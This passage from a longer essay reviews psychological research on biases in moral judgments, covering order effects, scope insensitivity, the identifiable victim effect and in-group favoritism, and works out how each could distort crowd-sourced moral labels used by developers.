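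Comparing cases can also reverse their ranking, as it did in the studies of direct and indirect killing in *Moral preference reversals*. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023) presented an early version of this research as a poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*. In that version, 305 online workers rated how morally right it was to kill one person. In one version of each dilemma, the killing was direct and violent and saved 100 people. In the other, it was indirect and saved five. People who saw only one version rated the violent killing at 0.13 on average and the indirect killing at 1.32. People who saw both rated the violent killing at 0.59 and the indirect killing at 0.50.

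The large gap in favor of the indirect killing clearly disappeared, but a difference of 0.09 points in the other direction is weak evidence that people who compare the acts prefer the violent one. The reversal is more credible because the published article reports it both between and within subjects, across three of its six studies. The ratings probably change because a rater who sees only one case can easily tell that the killing is violent but has nothing to compare the number 100 with.

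The other reversals in the article came from changing the task. In a matching task, people fill in a missing number of lives to make two acts equally right. If someone answers that a violent killing would have to save 40 people to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five, their answer implies that a violent killing that saves 100 is better than the indirect one. In Landy and colleagues' poster, matching answers implied a preference for the violent act in 92% of pairs, but people who chose between the acts preferred it in only 60%. When 134 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, the figures were 86% for matching and 53% for choosing or rating. The matching task may cause part of this difference, because a person who thinks that no number of lives could justify the violent killing cannot express that view by entering a number.

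Such reversals also occur in medical judgments. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports three studies with 500 participants. They prioritized a treatment's effectiveness over patients' quality of life more in matching than in choosing or rating, and more when they saw the treatments together than in sequence. A dataset of separate ratings could therefore rank the same two actions differently from a dataset of paired choices, such as Lourie and colleagues', even if the same people labeled both datasets.

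### A labeling queue

Suppose a developer wants a label for the switch case in a batch that also contains the footbridge case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results supply realistic numbers: a mean of 3.2 when raters see the switch first, a mean of 4.2 when they see it second, and a standard deviation of about 1.6 within each order. If every rater sees the footbridge first, the mean converges to 4.2. If software shuffles the two cases separately for each rater, about half see each order and the mean converges to 3.7. The difference between the two halves becomes individual error, which raises the variance of a single rating from about 2.56 to about 2.81.

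The table shows how far the mean typically is from 3.2, the average judgment of people who have not seen another case first. That judgment isn't necessarily correct, since the footbridge case may draw attention to something people had overlooked.

| How raters meet the switch case | Typical distance with 25 raters | With 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Always after the footbridge | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| In an order shuffled for each rater | 0.60 | 0.50 |
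| Always first | 0.32 | 0.05 |

Shuffling removes half of the shift. The remaining half point is the average effect of having judged other cases. In a longer queue, the size of this effect depends on how long a case's influence lasts. If ten cases come in random order, the footbridge comes immediately before the switch one time in ten, so an influence lasting only one case would move the mean by 0.1 points. An influence lasting the rest of the queue would move it by 0.5 points, because the footbridge comes before the switch half the time. Wiegmann and colleagues' participants still judged the switch harshly four cases after the footbridge, though the similar cases in between may have prolonged the influence.

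The software has to shuffle the cases separately for each rater. If a developer shuffles the dataset once and gives everyone the same file, all the raters still see each case right after the same previous one. The order effect then varies from case to case, but the raters still share it on any one case. Even separate shuffling doesn't change which cases are in the batch. Raters who judge a petty theft among killings may rate it differently from raters who judge it among other thefts, even if no two of them see the cases in the same order.

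## How many victims there are and whether they are identified

Raters who judge one case at a time have little to compare the number of victims with, as the sacrificial dilemmas showed, so their judgments may hardly respond to that number. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Writers often confuse it with the identifiable victim effect, people's greater readiness to help a specified person, because an appeal that shows one named child differs from an appeal that gives figures for millions both in the number of victims and in whether they are identified. The evidence for scope insensitivity is much better than the evidence for the identifiable victim effect.

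### Birds in oil ponds

In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls how much their households would pay, through higher prices, for wire nets over waste-oil ponds where migrating birds were dying. One group read that the nets would prevent 2,000 deaths, a second 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. None of the differences was statistically significant. The average offer per bird fell from about 4 cents in the first group to less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

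Offers varied widely within each group, so the averages are imprecise. The third group was asked about a hundred times as many birds as the first. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between their average offers runs from −$21 to +$37, so the study could have missed an increase of nearly half, but not a doubling. It also seems unlikely that a minority scaled their offers to the number of birds, because even a few such people would have pulled the third group's average far above $88. Desvousges and colleagues excluded 29% of the answers, mostly from people who named no figure or objected to the whole exercise, but also some very large offers. Other ways of screening the answers led to the same conclusions.

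Exxon commissioned the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected the authorities to use a survey of this kind to put a price on the damage. It stood to benefit from a result that made such surveys look unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, writes in the second edition that Exxon did not influence which topics the researchers chose or how they conducted the studies.

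Critics also dispute the interpretation. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that the questionnaires also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so someone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small numbers. Household budgets limit the answers too, since few people who offer $80 for 2,000 birds could afford to offer $8,000 for 200,000. Economic theory requires only that the offer rise, not that it rise in proportion. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson argues that insensitivity is unlikely to be a general feature of such surveys. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about preventing Arctic oil spills of four sizes, and the results of their main analysis were ambiguous. The debate continues, with Whitehead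 (2024) defending the surveys against a later paper by Desvousges and two colleagues.

These criticisms make the bird study weak evidence about how much people value birds, but they matter less for labels. A rater has no budget to protect, and one who responds to the percentages instead of the number of deaths still gives answers that hardly vary with that number.

### A curve for human lives

The same flattening appears when the victims are people. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, cite experiments on the death tolls of wars in which people's sense of a war's magnitude followed a power function of the number of deaths. If $n$ is the number of victims, the response is

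$$R = k\,n^{a}$$

where $k$ is the response to a single victim and $a$ says how fast the response grows. With $a = 1$, twice as many victims draw twice the response. With $a = 0$, the number makes no difference. The estimate for wars was 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. The average offers in the bird study imply an exponent of about 0.02.

Suppose $a$ is 0.3. Then a thousand times as many victims draw about eight times the response, because $1000^{0.3}$ is about 7.9. Doubling the response takes about ten times as many victims. The thousandth victim adds about a quarter of one percent as much as the first.

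The curve also makes the total response depend on how the victims are grouped. One flood that kills 1,000 people gets a response of 7.9, in units of the response to a single death. If people separately judge ten floods that kill 100 people each, every flood gets 4.0, for a total of 40. Most people would agree that dividing the same deaths among ten news reports does not make them five times as bad. This inconsistency is a reason to suspect an error, even without settling how much a death should count. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, calls the pattern incoherent, because people protect a life vigorously when it is the only one at risk but value it much less when it is one of many.

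Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people judged a program that saved a fixed number of lives as significantly more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. People fall back on the proportion of lives saved because it has a fixed range, from 0 to 100%, whereas a number of lives is hard to judge on its own.

Some researchers claim that the response can even fall as the number of victims rises, an effect they call compassion fade. This stronger claim is less certain and may not describe most people. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports such a decline, but only among people who did not consider themselves environmentalists.

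When the exponent $a$ is between 0 and 1, raters on average still put the cases in the right order, but the gaps between their ratings are too small. Suppose a worse case gets an average rating three points higher than a milder one, separate groups rate the two, and ratings have a standard deviation of 25. Chance reverses the order about a third of the time with 25 raters per case, but less than 1% of the time with 1,000. Adding raters therefore makes the ranking more reliable but does not widen the three-point gap.

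But a weak response to numbers also lets other features override them. If some feature of a case multiplies the response by $m$, it makes up for a difference in numbers of up to

$$\frac{n_2}{n_1} = m^{1/a}$$

A feature that doubles people's concern can outweigh twice as many victims when $a = 1$, and ten times as many when $a = 0.3$. If the feature is irrelevant, the ranking is wrong, and adding raters makes the wrong ranking more certain.

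### Numbers one at a time and side by side

People can neglect the number of victims even when they think it matters. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee and colleagues, people asked to help save 200 polar bears offered no more than others asked to help save 100, but people who saw both requests offered almost twice as much for the 200. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, explains such results by how easily people can evaluate a feature in isolation and whether they think it should influence the decision. Almost everyone thinks the number of victims should matter, but it is hard to evaluate without a second number for comparison.

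Erlandsson tested the explanation on seven features that can influence helping, in ten experiments with 9,187 online participants. The participants evaluated medical projects, each of which could treat a stated number of patients for a fixed sum. Some rated one project from 0 to 100, some rated two side by side, and others had to choose between two. In the comparisons below, one project treats fewer patients but has a feature that might attract support. The choice figures come from groups of about 60 to 130 people.

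| Smaller group against larger group | Average ratings, one at a time | Average ratings, side by side | Chose the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 identified child against 3 unidentified (cancer) | 80 and 80 | 63 and 87 | 13% |
| 1 identified adult against 3 unidentified (COVID-19) | 56 and 60 | 49 and 77 | 13% |
| All 4 patients in need against 6 out of 100 | 73 and 44 | 80 and 63 | 46% |
| 1 relative against 3 strangers | 70 and 63 | 71 and 76 | 70% |
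| 4 fellow citizens against 6 foreigners | 68 and 72 | 71 and 75 | 47% |
| 4 patients now against 6 in a year | 69 and 70 | 80 and 71 | 80% |
| 4 children against 6 adults | 65 and 67 | 74 and 76 | 60% |
| 4 with healthy habits against 6 who smoke, drink and overeat | 65 and 65 | 63 and 69 | 59% |
| 4 women against 6 men | 67 and 71 | 66 and 73 | 31% |

The two comparisons with identified patients fit the explanation best. People who saw only one project rated helping a single identified patient about as highly as helping three unidentified ones. People who saw both strongly favored helping the three. So whatever appeal a name and a picture had, hardly anyone acted on it once they could see that doing so would save fewer lives.

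Erlandsson also varied the number of patients while keeping everything else the same, though the article focuses on the other features. In the six experiments that allow a clean comparison, increasing the number of patients from four to six at no extra cost raised separate ratings by about three points on average (d ≈ 0.1). In one experiment, ratings fell slightly.

People who see both options don't always favor the one that helps more people. They still rated treating all of a small group above treating more people from a large one, and most chose four patients now over six next year. Their preferences also depended on whether they rated the options or chose between them. In side-by-side ratings, the project for three strangers scored above the project for one relative, but 70% of those who had to choose picked the relative. People rated projects for six women and six men almost identically,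 and 63 of 75 split the money evenly between them. Yet 78% of those who had to choose picked the women, which shows that a forced choice can turn a preference too slight to show up in ratings into a large majority.

### Asking about one child first

Unit asking supplies a comparison without showing a second case. Hsee and colleagues asked people to imagine buying Christmas gifts for 20 children from poor families. Some first said how much they would give to one child and then how much to all 20, while others answered only the second question. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, repeated this with 984 Americans. The extra question raised the average gift to the 20 children from $47 to $90, an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 0.25.

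The likely reason is that a person who has just offered $10 for one child can see that giving the same $10 for 20 would be strange. Hsee and colleagues did not find that gifts then rose in proportion to the number of children, and people who give proportionally would soon run out of money. Unit asking makes people give more weight to the number of children, but it doesn't show that $90 is closer than $47 to what they ought to give. The first answer also works as an anchor, so an unusually high or low one could distort the second.

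### The case for the identifiable victim effect

In 1987 the American public sent more than $700,000 to help Jessica McClure, a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. The economist Thomas Schelling had written in 1968 that the death of a particular person arouses anxiety, guilt and awe, but that most of this disappears when the death is a statistic. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tested four possible causes of this difference. Known victims are more vivid, they are certain to suffer while statistical victims are only likely to, and people judge their plight after the accident rather than before it. The fourth possible cause is that a single known victim is the whole group in danger, so saving that victim saves 100% of it. They found strong support only for this last cause, which is the proportion effect again.

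Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, suspected that identification also had an effect of its own. This is hard to test because people learn something about the victim from a name or photograph and may respond to that. Small and Loewenstein therefore varied only whether chance had already picked the victim. Students received $10 each, half of them lost it in a draw, and each of the others could share with one anonymous loser. Those who drew the loser's number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it after deciding gave $2.12.

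In a second experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh could give some of a $5 payment toward a house for a needy family. They gave $2.93 if the letter said that the charity had already selected the family from a list, and $2.33 if it said that the charity would select one. In either case, they did not learn which family it was. Both results only just reached significance (p = 0.02 and p = 0.05).

In the best-known experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006, *Sympathy and callousness*) paid 121 people on a university campus $5 each to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter from Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read about her poverty. Others read figures about hunger affecting millions of Africans. Those who read about Rokia donated $2.83 on average, while those who read the figures donated $1.17.

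Half of the participants had first read a short lesson saying that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. In this group, gifts were $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistical victims. The lesson made the two amounts similar by reducing gifts to Rokia, without increasing gifts to the statistical victims. In a further experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story also reduced gifts, from $2.38 to $1.43.

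Small and colleagues claim only that people care inconsistently about victims. They do not claim that people give too much to Rokia or too little to the others, because nobody knows the correct amount to give. Removing the inconsistency can leave everyone worse off. Small and colleagues suggest that public sympathy for known victims may be a "second best" because, although it directs money inefficiently, people might give less in total without it. That gives a charity a good reason to put a child on its poster, but it doesn't show that the child matters more.

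In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) argued that identifying victims increases giving only when there is a single victim. They told 247 Israeli students about either one sick child or eight sick children who needed a drug costing 1.5 million shekels in total. Adding ages, names and a photograph raised the average offer for one child from 47 to 84 shekels but barely changed the offer for eight, which went from 44 to 43. In a later experiment with real money, 78 students gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to an identified group of eight. If this is right, the larger number of victims roughly halved what people gave, whereas merely neglecting the number would have left it unchanged.

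### The case against it

Most of these experiments had between 30 and 60 people in each group, and larger ones have mostly failed to find the effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identification and helping, equivalent to a d of 0.1. The largest experiments found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later reanalyzed the same results and found signs that journals had favored positive ones. After they corrected for this, the correlation was 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

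Maier and colleagues also tried to reproduce the Rokia experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records the attempt as a failure. Identification explained 0.0% of the variation, with a confidence interval extending only to 0.3%. In the original experiment, the gap between $2.83 and $1.17 was equivalent to a d of about 0.85, and the replication would have detected an effect that large. The failure also casts doubt on the perverse result of teaching people about the effect, since the lesson can't have removed extra generosity toward an identified victim if there was none.

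Part of the original difference may have had other causes. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, note that Rokia's appeal had a photograph, told a story, concerned a child and explained how the money would help. The statistical appeal listed facts about populations that included adults, had no picture and did not explain how the money would help. Hart and colleagues made the appeals more alike and varied the pictures separately from the text. In two experiments, with 924 and 1,085 people, they found no difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many.

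A preregistered replication of Kogut and Ritov's work recruited 2,003 Americans and also found no effect. Participants offered about the same amount from an imaginary $5 whether it would help one child or eight, and whether or not they were given names and faces. Giving the children American or Russian names did not produce the effect either. The original participants were Israeli students, and the effect may have existed among them, but a tendency that disappears in another country would be a poor candidate for a bias shared by everyone.

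Identifying victims still has some effect, though not on donations. In Moche and colleagues' studies, more identifying detail led people to report stronger feelings but did not increase what they offered. In one study, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer aroused more feeling than a description of a hospital's work, but people offered less. Erlandsson found that people who rated one project at a time rated three identified patients higher than three unidentified ones, 87 against 80 in one experiment and 70 against 60 in the other, but did not set aside significantly more money for them. When people had to choose between the two projects, 73% and 65% picked the identified patients. Identification thus seems to raise approval and sway choices when the numbers of victims are equal, but when people can compare the options, they clearly favor helping a larger number over helping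 identified victims.

### Donations and verdicts

Nearly all of this evidence is about money, much of it hypothetical, and a moral label is a different kind of response. People can give a dollar to one charity and not to another without judging either decision right or wrong. In the Rokia experiment, Small and colleagues collected donations and also asked people how upsetting the situation was, how far they had a moral responsibility to help, and how appropriate it was to give. Donations differed significantly between Rokia and the statistical victims, but these answers did not, so the researchers would have found no significant effect if they had collected only labels like these.

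The failed replications are therefore weaker evidence about labels than about fundraising. Erlandsson did find an effect on ratings of how good a project was and how worthy of funding, which are closer to labels. But participants in the American replication also answered whether they had a moral responsibility to help the children, and identification made no difference to their answers. The safest conclusion is that identification may add a few points to ratings of whom to help but has not been shown to affect judgments of what is wrong.

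The effect may even reverse for judgments of policy. Hart and colleagues describe earlier research in which Americans supported welfare programs more after reading statistics about poverty than after reading about one poor person, perhaps because a single story leads readers to ask what that person did wrong. Small and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one and punished the identified one more. Since vignettes usually describe a particular wrongdoer, this anger may affect labels more than sympathy for victims does. The finding needs testing in samples as large as those that overturned the donation results.

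Scope insensitivity probably transfers to labels more readily, because it comes from the difficulty of judging a number in isolation, which raters face when they score one vignette at a time. But a rating scale can also flatten responses by itself. If a rater gives the murder of one person 98 out of 100 for wrongness, only two points remain for the murder of a thousand, so the small difference in scores doesn't show how much the rater cares.

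### Whether the numbers must count

John Taurek's article *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) defends ignoring the number of victims on philosophical grounds. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth of it. Taurek denied that we ought to save the five, because each person would lose only their own life, so none of the five would suffer a larger loss than David. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance.

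Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon made an influential reply. If one person is on each side, a coin toss is fair. If one side has a second person and we still toss the coin, the second person can object that we are treating the case exactly as we would if they were not there. To give their life any weight, we have to save the side with two people.

Even if Taurek is right, his argument doesn't fit how most people respond. It would justify an exponent of zero in choices between groups, not one of 0.3, and it does not apply to the shoppers, who were not choosing between groups of birds. Erlandsson asked participants to compare two projects and invited those who thought them equally good to let a random number decide. Taurek's followers would have done so, and half of them would have ended up with the single patient. Only 13% of participants chose that patient, so at most about 26% can have been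 choosing at random. The rest thought that three lives counted for more than one, so the equal ratings people gave when they saw one project at a time do not express a belief that numbers are irrelevant.

### Whether a known victim has a stronger claim

Some philosophers defend giving priority to identified victims. Suppose a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or improve the ventilation for 100,000 miners, which would lower each one's risk of death by 1 in 50,000 and save two lives on average. Some philosophers, including Johann Frick, compare individuals' claims one at a time, as they stand when the decision is made. On this view, the trapped miner has the strongest claim because rescue would prevent a certain death, while better ventilation would only slightly reduce the risk to each of the others. This holds even though the rescue saves fewer people.

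Critics answer that two of the 100,000 will die, and that their deaths will be just as bad even though nobody knew beforehand who they would be. The miners might also all have agreed in advance to spend the money on ventilation, since that gives each of them a better chance of survival. The disagreement is serious, so a rater who favors the trapped miner has not clearly made a mistake.

But the defense depends on how risk is distributed, not on what an observer knows. The hungry children counted in Save the Children's figures were already in danger, just as Rokia was, but readers had not seen their faces. The families in Pittsburgh needed a house just as badly before the charity made its selection as after. Judging a named victim's claim to be stronger than that of an unnamed person in the same danger requires some other justification, such as a personal relationship with the victim.

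## Favoring one's own group

People most often put one person's needs before another's because of a personal relationship, and many also favor those who share their country, religion or party. If raters show this preference in their judgments, those from rival groups pull the mean in opposite directions. The remaining bias depends on how many raters come from each group.

### How the mix of raters sets the bias

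Suppose that a member of group A quarrels with a member of group B, and raters score from 0 to 100 how far the member of A was in the right. Every rater leans $D$ points toward the home side. (The capital letter distinguishes this number of points from Cohen's d.) If a share $p$ of the raters belong to A and a share $q$ belong to B, the net bias in the mean is

$$Dp - Dq = D(p - q)$$

With $D = 10$ and a pool that is 70% A and 30% B, the bias is 10 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 4 points in favor of A. This is the value of the shared bias $b$ in the general formula for the error of a mean, and hiring more raters in the same proportions does not change it. In a balanced pool, the bias is zero.

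Raters in a balanced pool favor their own group as much as before, but their favoritism now counts as individual error. If a developer draws them at random from an evenly divided population, favoritism adds $D^2$, or 100, to the variance of a single rating. If other causes produce a standard deviation of 20, the variance rises from 400 to 500, and a larger crowd averages out the increase. A quota of exactly half from each group removes the effect of favoritism from the mean.

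A majority vote can magnify a small imbalance. Suppose the two people are equally in the right and each rater has a 60% chance of siding with the person from their own group. In the 70/30 pool, 54% of votes go to A. According to the earlier table for majority votes, a majority of 1,001 such raters would side with A more than 99% of the time.

Drawing half the raters from each group removes the bias only if both groups favor their own side equally. If members of A shift their ratings 10 points toward A and members of B shift theirs 4 points toward B, the pooled average still favors A by 3 points. This remaining bias can't be detected by comparing the two groups' average ratings of a quarrel between them, because those averages differ by 14 points whether the shifts are 10 and 4 or 7 and 7.

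The shares $p$ and $q$ also change from case to case. A pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans is balanced for a quarrel between an American Democrat and an American Republican. The same pool has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$ for a quarrel between an American and a Kenyan, so all 10 points of bias remain. Replacing one rater in twenty with a Kenyan reduces the bias only to 9 points.

Raters from third countries may not be neutral either. idw's *People like to share* (2026), a news release on an experiment in 25 nations, reports that people valued the outcomes of someone from another nation more when they thought that nation was similar to their own. Hendrycks and colleagues' Canadian and British raters might therefore favor an American in a dispute with a Kenyan.

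A developer can recruit more foreigners, but animals and people who are not yet born can't rate anything. If a vignette asks whether a town may bury waste that will poison its inhabitants two centuries from now, every rater belongs to the generation that benefits, so $q$ is zero no matter whom the developer recruits. People disagree about how much weight distant generations and animals should get, so some of the raters' preference for their own group may be justified. But averaging doesn't reduce whatever part of it is an error.

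### Favoritism between arbitrary groups

People can favor their own group even without a history of conflict with another group. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues published in 1971. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The researchers then told each of them privately which group they belonged to, such as the "overestimators" or the "Klee group", but had assigned the groups at random. No participant knew who else was in which group.

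Participants next divided money between anonymous members of the two groups by choosing from tables of possible payments. Some options gave the most to both groups combined, some split the money equally, and some gave the participant's own group less than it could have had but put it further ahead of the other. Participants consistently favored their own group, even when that made the combined total smaller. Their choices didn't affect their own payment.

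Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also describe a study by Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, which found favoritism between such groups in every country tested, to varying degrees. An earlier meta-analysis by Fischer and Derham (2016), *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?*, combined 269 samples from 18 societies, with 21,266 participants and both artificial and real groups. The average bias corresponded to a correlation of about 0.35 between group membership and favorable treatment. Differences between societies accounted for only about 9% of the variation in results. The average bias in British samples was half that in American samples. Each country had more than 70 samples, but the two countries' studies may have used different groups and measures.

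*Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that Tajfel's design gave participants nothing to go on except group membership. They could not reward merit or need, the payment tables drew attention to the contrast between groups, and participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to see. This is a good reason not to assume the effect is as large in moral labels, because a vignette describes what someone did, which usually gives the rater more to go on than the person's group. But the experiments show that people can start favoring their own group even when its members have no shared past and no relationship with each other.

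### Cooperation with insiders and outsiders

A larger body of evidence comes from games in which favoring someone costs the player money. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, found that people cooperate more with members of their own group than with outsiders, with an average Cohen's d of 0.32. The effect was 0.19 in games without mutual dependence, such as the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. It was 0.42 in social dilemmas, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by holding back. People favored their own group more than they penalized outsiders.

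The gap between 0.19 and 0.42 suggests that much of the favoritism in social dilemmas comes from expectations about what the other player will do. Someone who expects more generosity from insiders has a reason to risk more on them, even without caring about them more. A rater who judges strangers in a vignette gets nothing back from them, so 0.19 is probably the better guide to favoritism in labels.

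In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) tested 18,411 people, with samples that reflected each nation's mix of ages, genders and incomes. Participants received 10 units of (mostly imaginary) money and decided how many to give to a partner, who would receive double that amount. The partner faced the same choice. Each participant made 12 such decisions, and the partner was a compatriot, a foreigner or someone of unstated nationality.

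People gave more to compatriots than to the other partners in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The overall effect size was d = 0.22, and national values ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. The effect was 0.23 in the United States, 0.40 in Canada and 0.17 in the United Kingdom. Most national samples had about 400 people, so chance explains some of this spread. Neither the strength of a nation's legal institutions nor its religiosity predicted its favoritism. Participants were no more partial when they knew their choices would appear online under a pseudonym, which counts against the idea that people favor compatriots only to protect their reputation. They expected compatriots to give more, and these expectations correlated with their favoritism.

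The direction of the effect is therefore shared across nations, but much less so across individuals. Romano and colleagues found that favoritism varied nearly ten times as much within nations as between them. If people's leanings follow a bell curve, the published average and spread imply that only about 59% gave more to compatriots, while 41% leaned the other way. This estimate is rough because each person made only a few decisions, so chance could strongly affect individual results. Averaging over a pool of compatriots would still leave a bias, because they favor their own nation on average.

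### Verdicts on what other people did

The evidence is more mixed for judging harm than for sharing money. In *Does it matter who harmed whom?*, McKee, Kim and colleagues (2023) had 6,354 people in six countries rate the wrongness of harmful acts from 1 to 100. In one vignette, a woman pours hot coffee on a man for insulting her. The person who did the harm and the victim could each be an insider, such as a relative of the rater, or an outsider, such as a stranger. Raters also reported how close they felt to each person. The table shows how ratings differed from ratings of an insider harming another insider, for raters who felt equally close to both people.

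| Who harmed whom | Emotional harm | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider harmed insider | +2.9 | +3.9 |
| Insider harmed outsider | +3.5 | +0.1 |
| Outsider harmed outsider | −1.9 | −2.3 |

Raters judged outsiders 3 to 4 points more harshly than insiders for the same act when the victim was an insider, but judged insiders 2 to 5 points more harshly than outsiders when the victim was an outsider. McKee and colleagues conclude that people generally condemn outsiders more, but the figures fit better with people judging harm between groups more harshly than harm within a group.

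But few people feel equally close to a relative and a stranger. McKee and colleagues' statistical model also predicts that raters who feel as much closer to the insider as the scale allows would rate an outsider's harm to an insider about 8 points worse than the same harm by the insider to the outsider. If the right rating lies halfway between, each rating is off by about 4 points. $D$ would then be nearer 4 than 10, and a 70/30 pool would have a bias of 1.6 points. The bias may well be even smaller for groups looser than a family.

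The raters' country made a larger difference than any of these effects. Ratings of emotional harm were about 15 points higher in Brazil than in China or the United States, although the Brazilian sample was also younger and mostly female. McKee and colleagues say the own-group effects were consistent across countries, but their main model assumes the same effect in all six countries, so it can't test this.

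Favoritism seems clearer in politics. *When do we care about political neutrality?* cites several studies in which partisans judged unethical behavior by their own side as less serious and more justified than the same behavior by the other side.

Court records can be used to test whether people whose job is to be impartial favor their own group. In India, largely arbitrary rules determine which judge hears a criminal case. Ash, Asher and colleagues (2025), in *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, used this and more than 5 million case records to test whether defendants did better with a judge of their own gender or religion. On average, they did not. According to the 2023 working paper, the data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.6 percentage points, whereas similar studies in other countries have usually found 5 to 20. In Israeli small claims courts, for example, Jewish and Arab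 judges each favored defendants from their own group. Ash and colleagues found signs that journals had published too few null results, so the 5-to-20-point range is probably too high. In India, they did find favoritism when judge and defendant shared a rare last name, which often indicates the same caste.

Ash and colleagues also point out that their comparison cannot detect a bias shared by Muslim and non-Muslim judges. If both groups were equally harsh on Muslims, a Muslim defendant would gain nothing from a Muslim judge, and the study would find no own-group bias. Averaging over a balanced pool of raters would not remove this prejudice, because its targets hold it too.

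### Harsher on one's own

People sometimes judge members of their own group more severely than outsiders, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. In an early experiment by Marques and colleagues, Belgian students rated likeable Belgian students above likeable North African ones, but rated unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans. The usual explanation is that a badly behaved member threatens the group's reputation. Tang, Shepherd and Kay (2023), in *Morality's role in the Black Sheep Effect*, trace the harsher judgments to worry about the group's cohesion.

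*Explaining Extremity in Evaluation of Group Members* (Bettencourt, Manning and colleagues, 2015) combined studies from before 2010. When someone had broken the group's norms in a bad way, raters evaluated insiders less favorably than outsiders (d = 0.61), a larger effect than any of the averages in the cooperation games. But many of the studies were small, and larger ones have cast doubt on the effect. *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States. In one, Americans read that either American or Australian basketball fans had started a fight at the Olympics, then rated how much blame and punishment the fans deserved. Across all six, the difference between insiders and outsiders was almost zero (d = −0.01), and the confidence interval excludes anything larger than 0.07. The experiments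 used new scenarios instead of repeating the old ones, so the effect might still exist in particular settings.

Studies of punishment by onlookers also give mixed results. According to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, onlookers in most standard experiments punish most harshly when an outsider wrongs an insider. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* notes that onlookers sometimes punish insiders more, for instance when they are sure of the person's guilt. Vignettes usually leave no doubt about who did what, so raters' labels for them may be more prone to this reversal than judgments of real disputes.

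If $D$ is negative, the bias is against the side with more raters, and balancing the pool still removes it. The harder problem for developers is that $D$ may be positive for some cases and negative for others in the same dataset, so no single correction works for all of them.

Bettencourt and colleagues also found a pattern that balancing the rater pool would not remove. When people read favorable information about someone, raters from high-status groups rated a low-status outsider above an identical member of their own group (d = 0.24), while raters from low-status groups preferred their own member (d = 0.64). Because both groups favored the low-status person, an evenly split pool would favor that person by about 0.44 standard deviations. These ratings often concerned matters such as competence, and raters may have reasoned that the low-status person had overcome more to reach the same point.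 The formula $D(p-q)$ holds only where the two groups' preferences run in opposite directions, so a developer has to check that they do.

### Whether partiality is a mistake

McKee and colleagues note that most traditional Western moral theories require impartiality, while some philosophers permit exceptions, such as parents favoring their own children. William Godwin defended a strict version of impartiality in 1793. He imagined a fire in which you can save only one of two people, Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, or his chambermaid. He thought you should save the archbishop even if the maid is your mother, because being your mother doesn't make her life more valuable.

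Bernard Williams thought such reasoning misunderstands what a relationship is. In his view, a man who sees his wife and a stranger drowning, and stops to ask whether morality permits him to save his wife, has had "one thought too many". Defenders of special obligations hold that being someone's parent, spouse or friend is itself a reason to put that person first, just as making a promise is a reason to keep it.

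Many impartialists reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Children do better if particular adults are responsible for them, so a rule that parents should put their own children first can be best for everyone. Robert Goodin argued similarly that duties to compatriots are duties we owe to all people, which states assign to particular agents. This justifies less than national loyalty usually demands, because if another state fails its citizens, everyone else becomes responsible for them. Others base duties to compatriots on shared laws and taxes. Critics reply that birthplace is a matter of luck, and that the people most in need are usually outside these systems.

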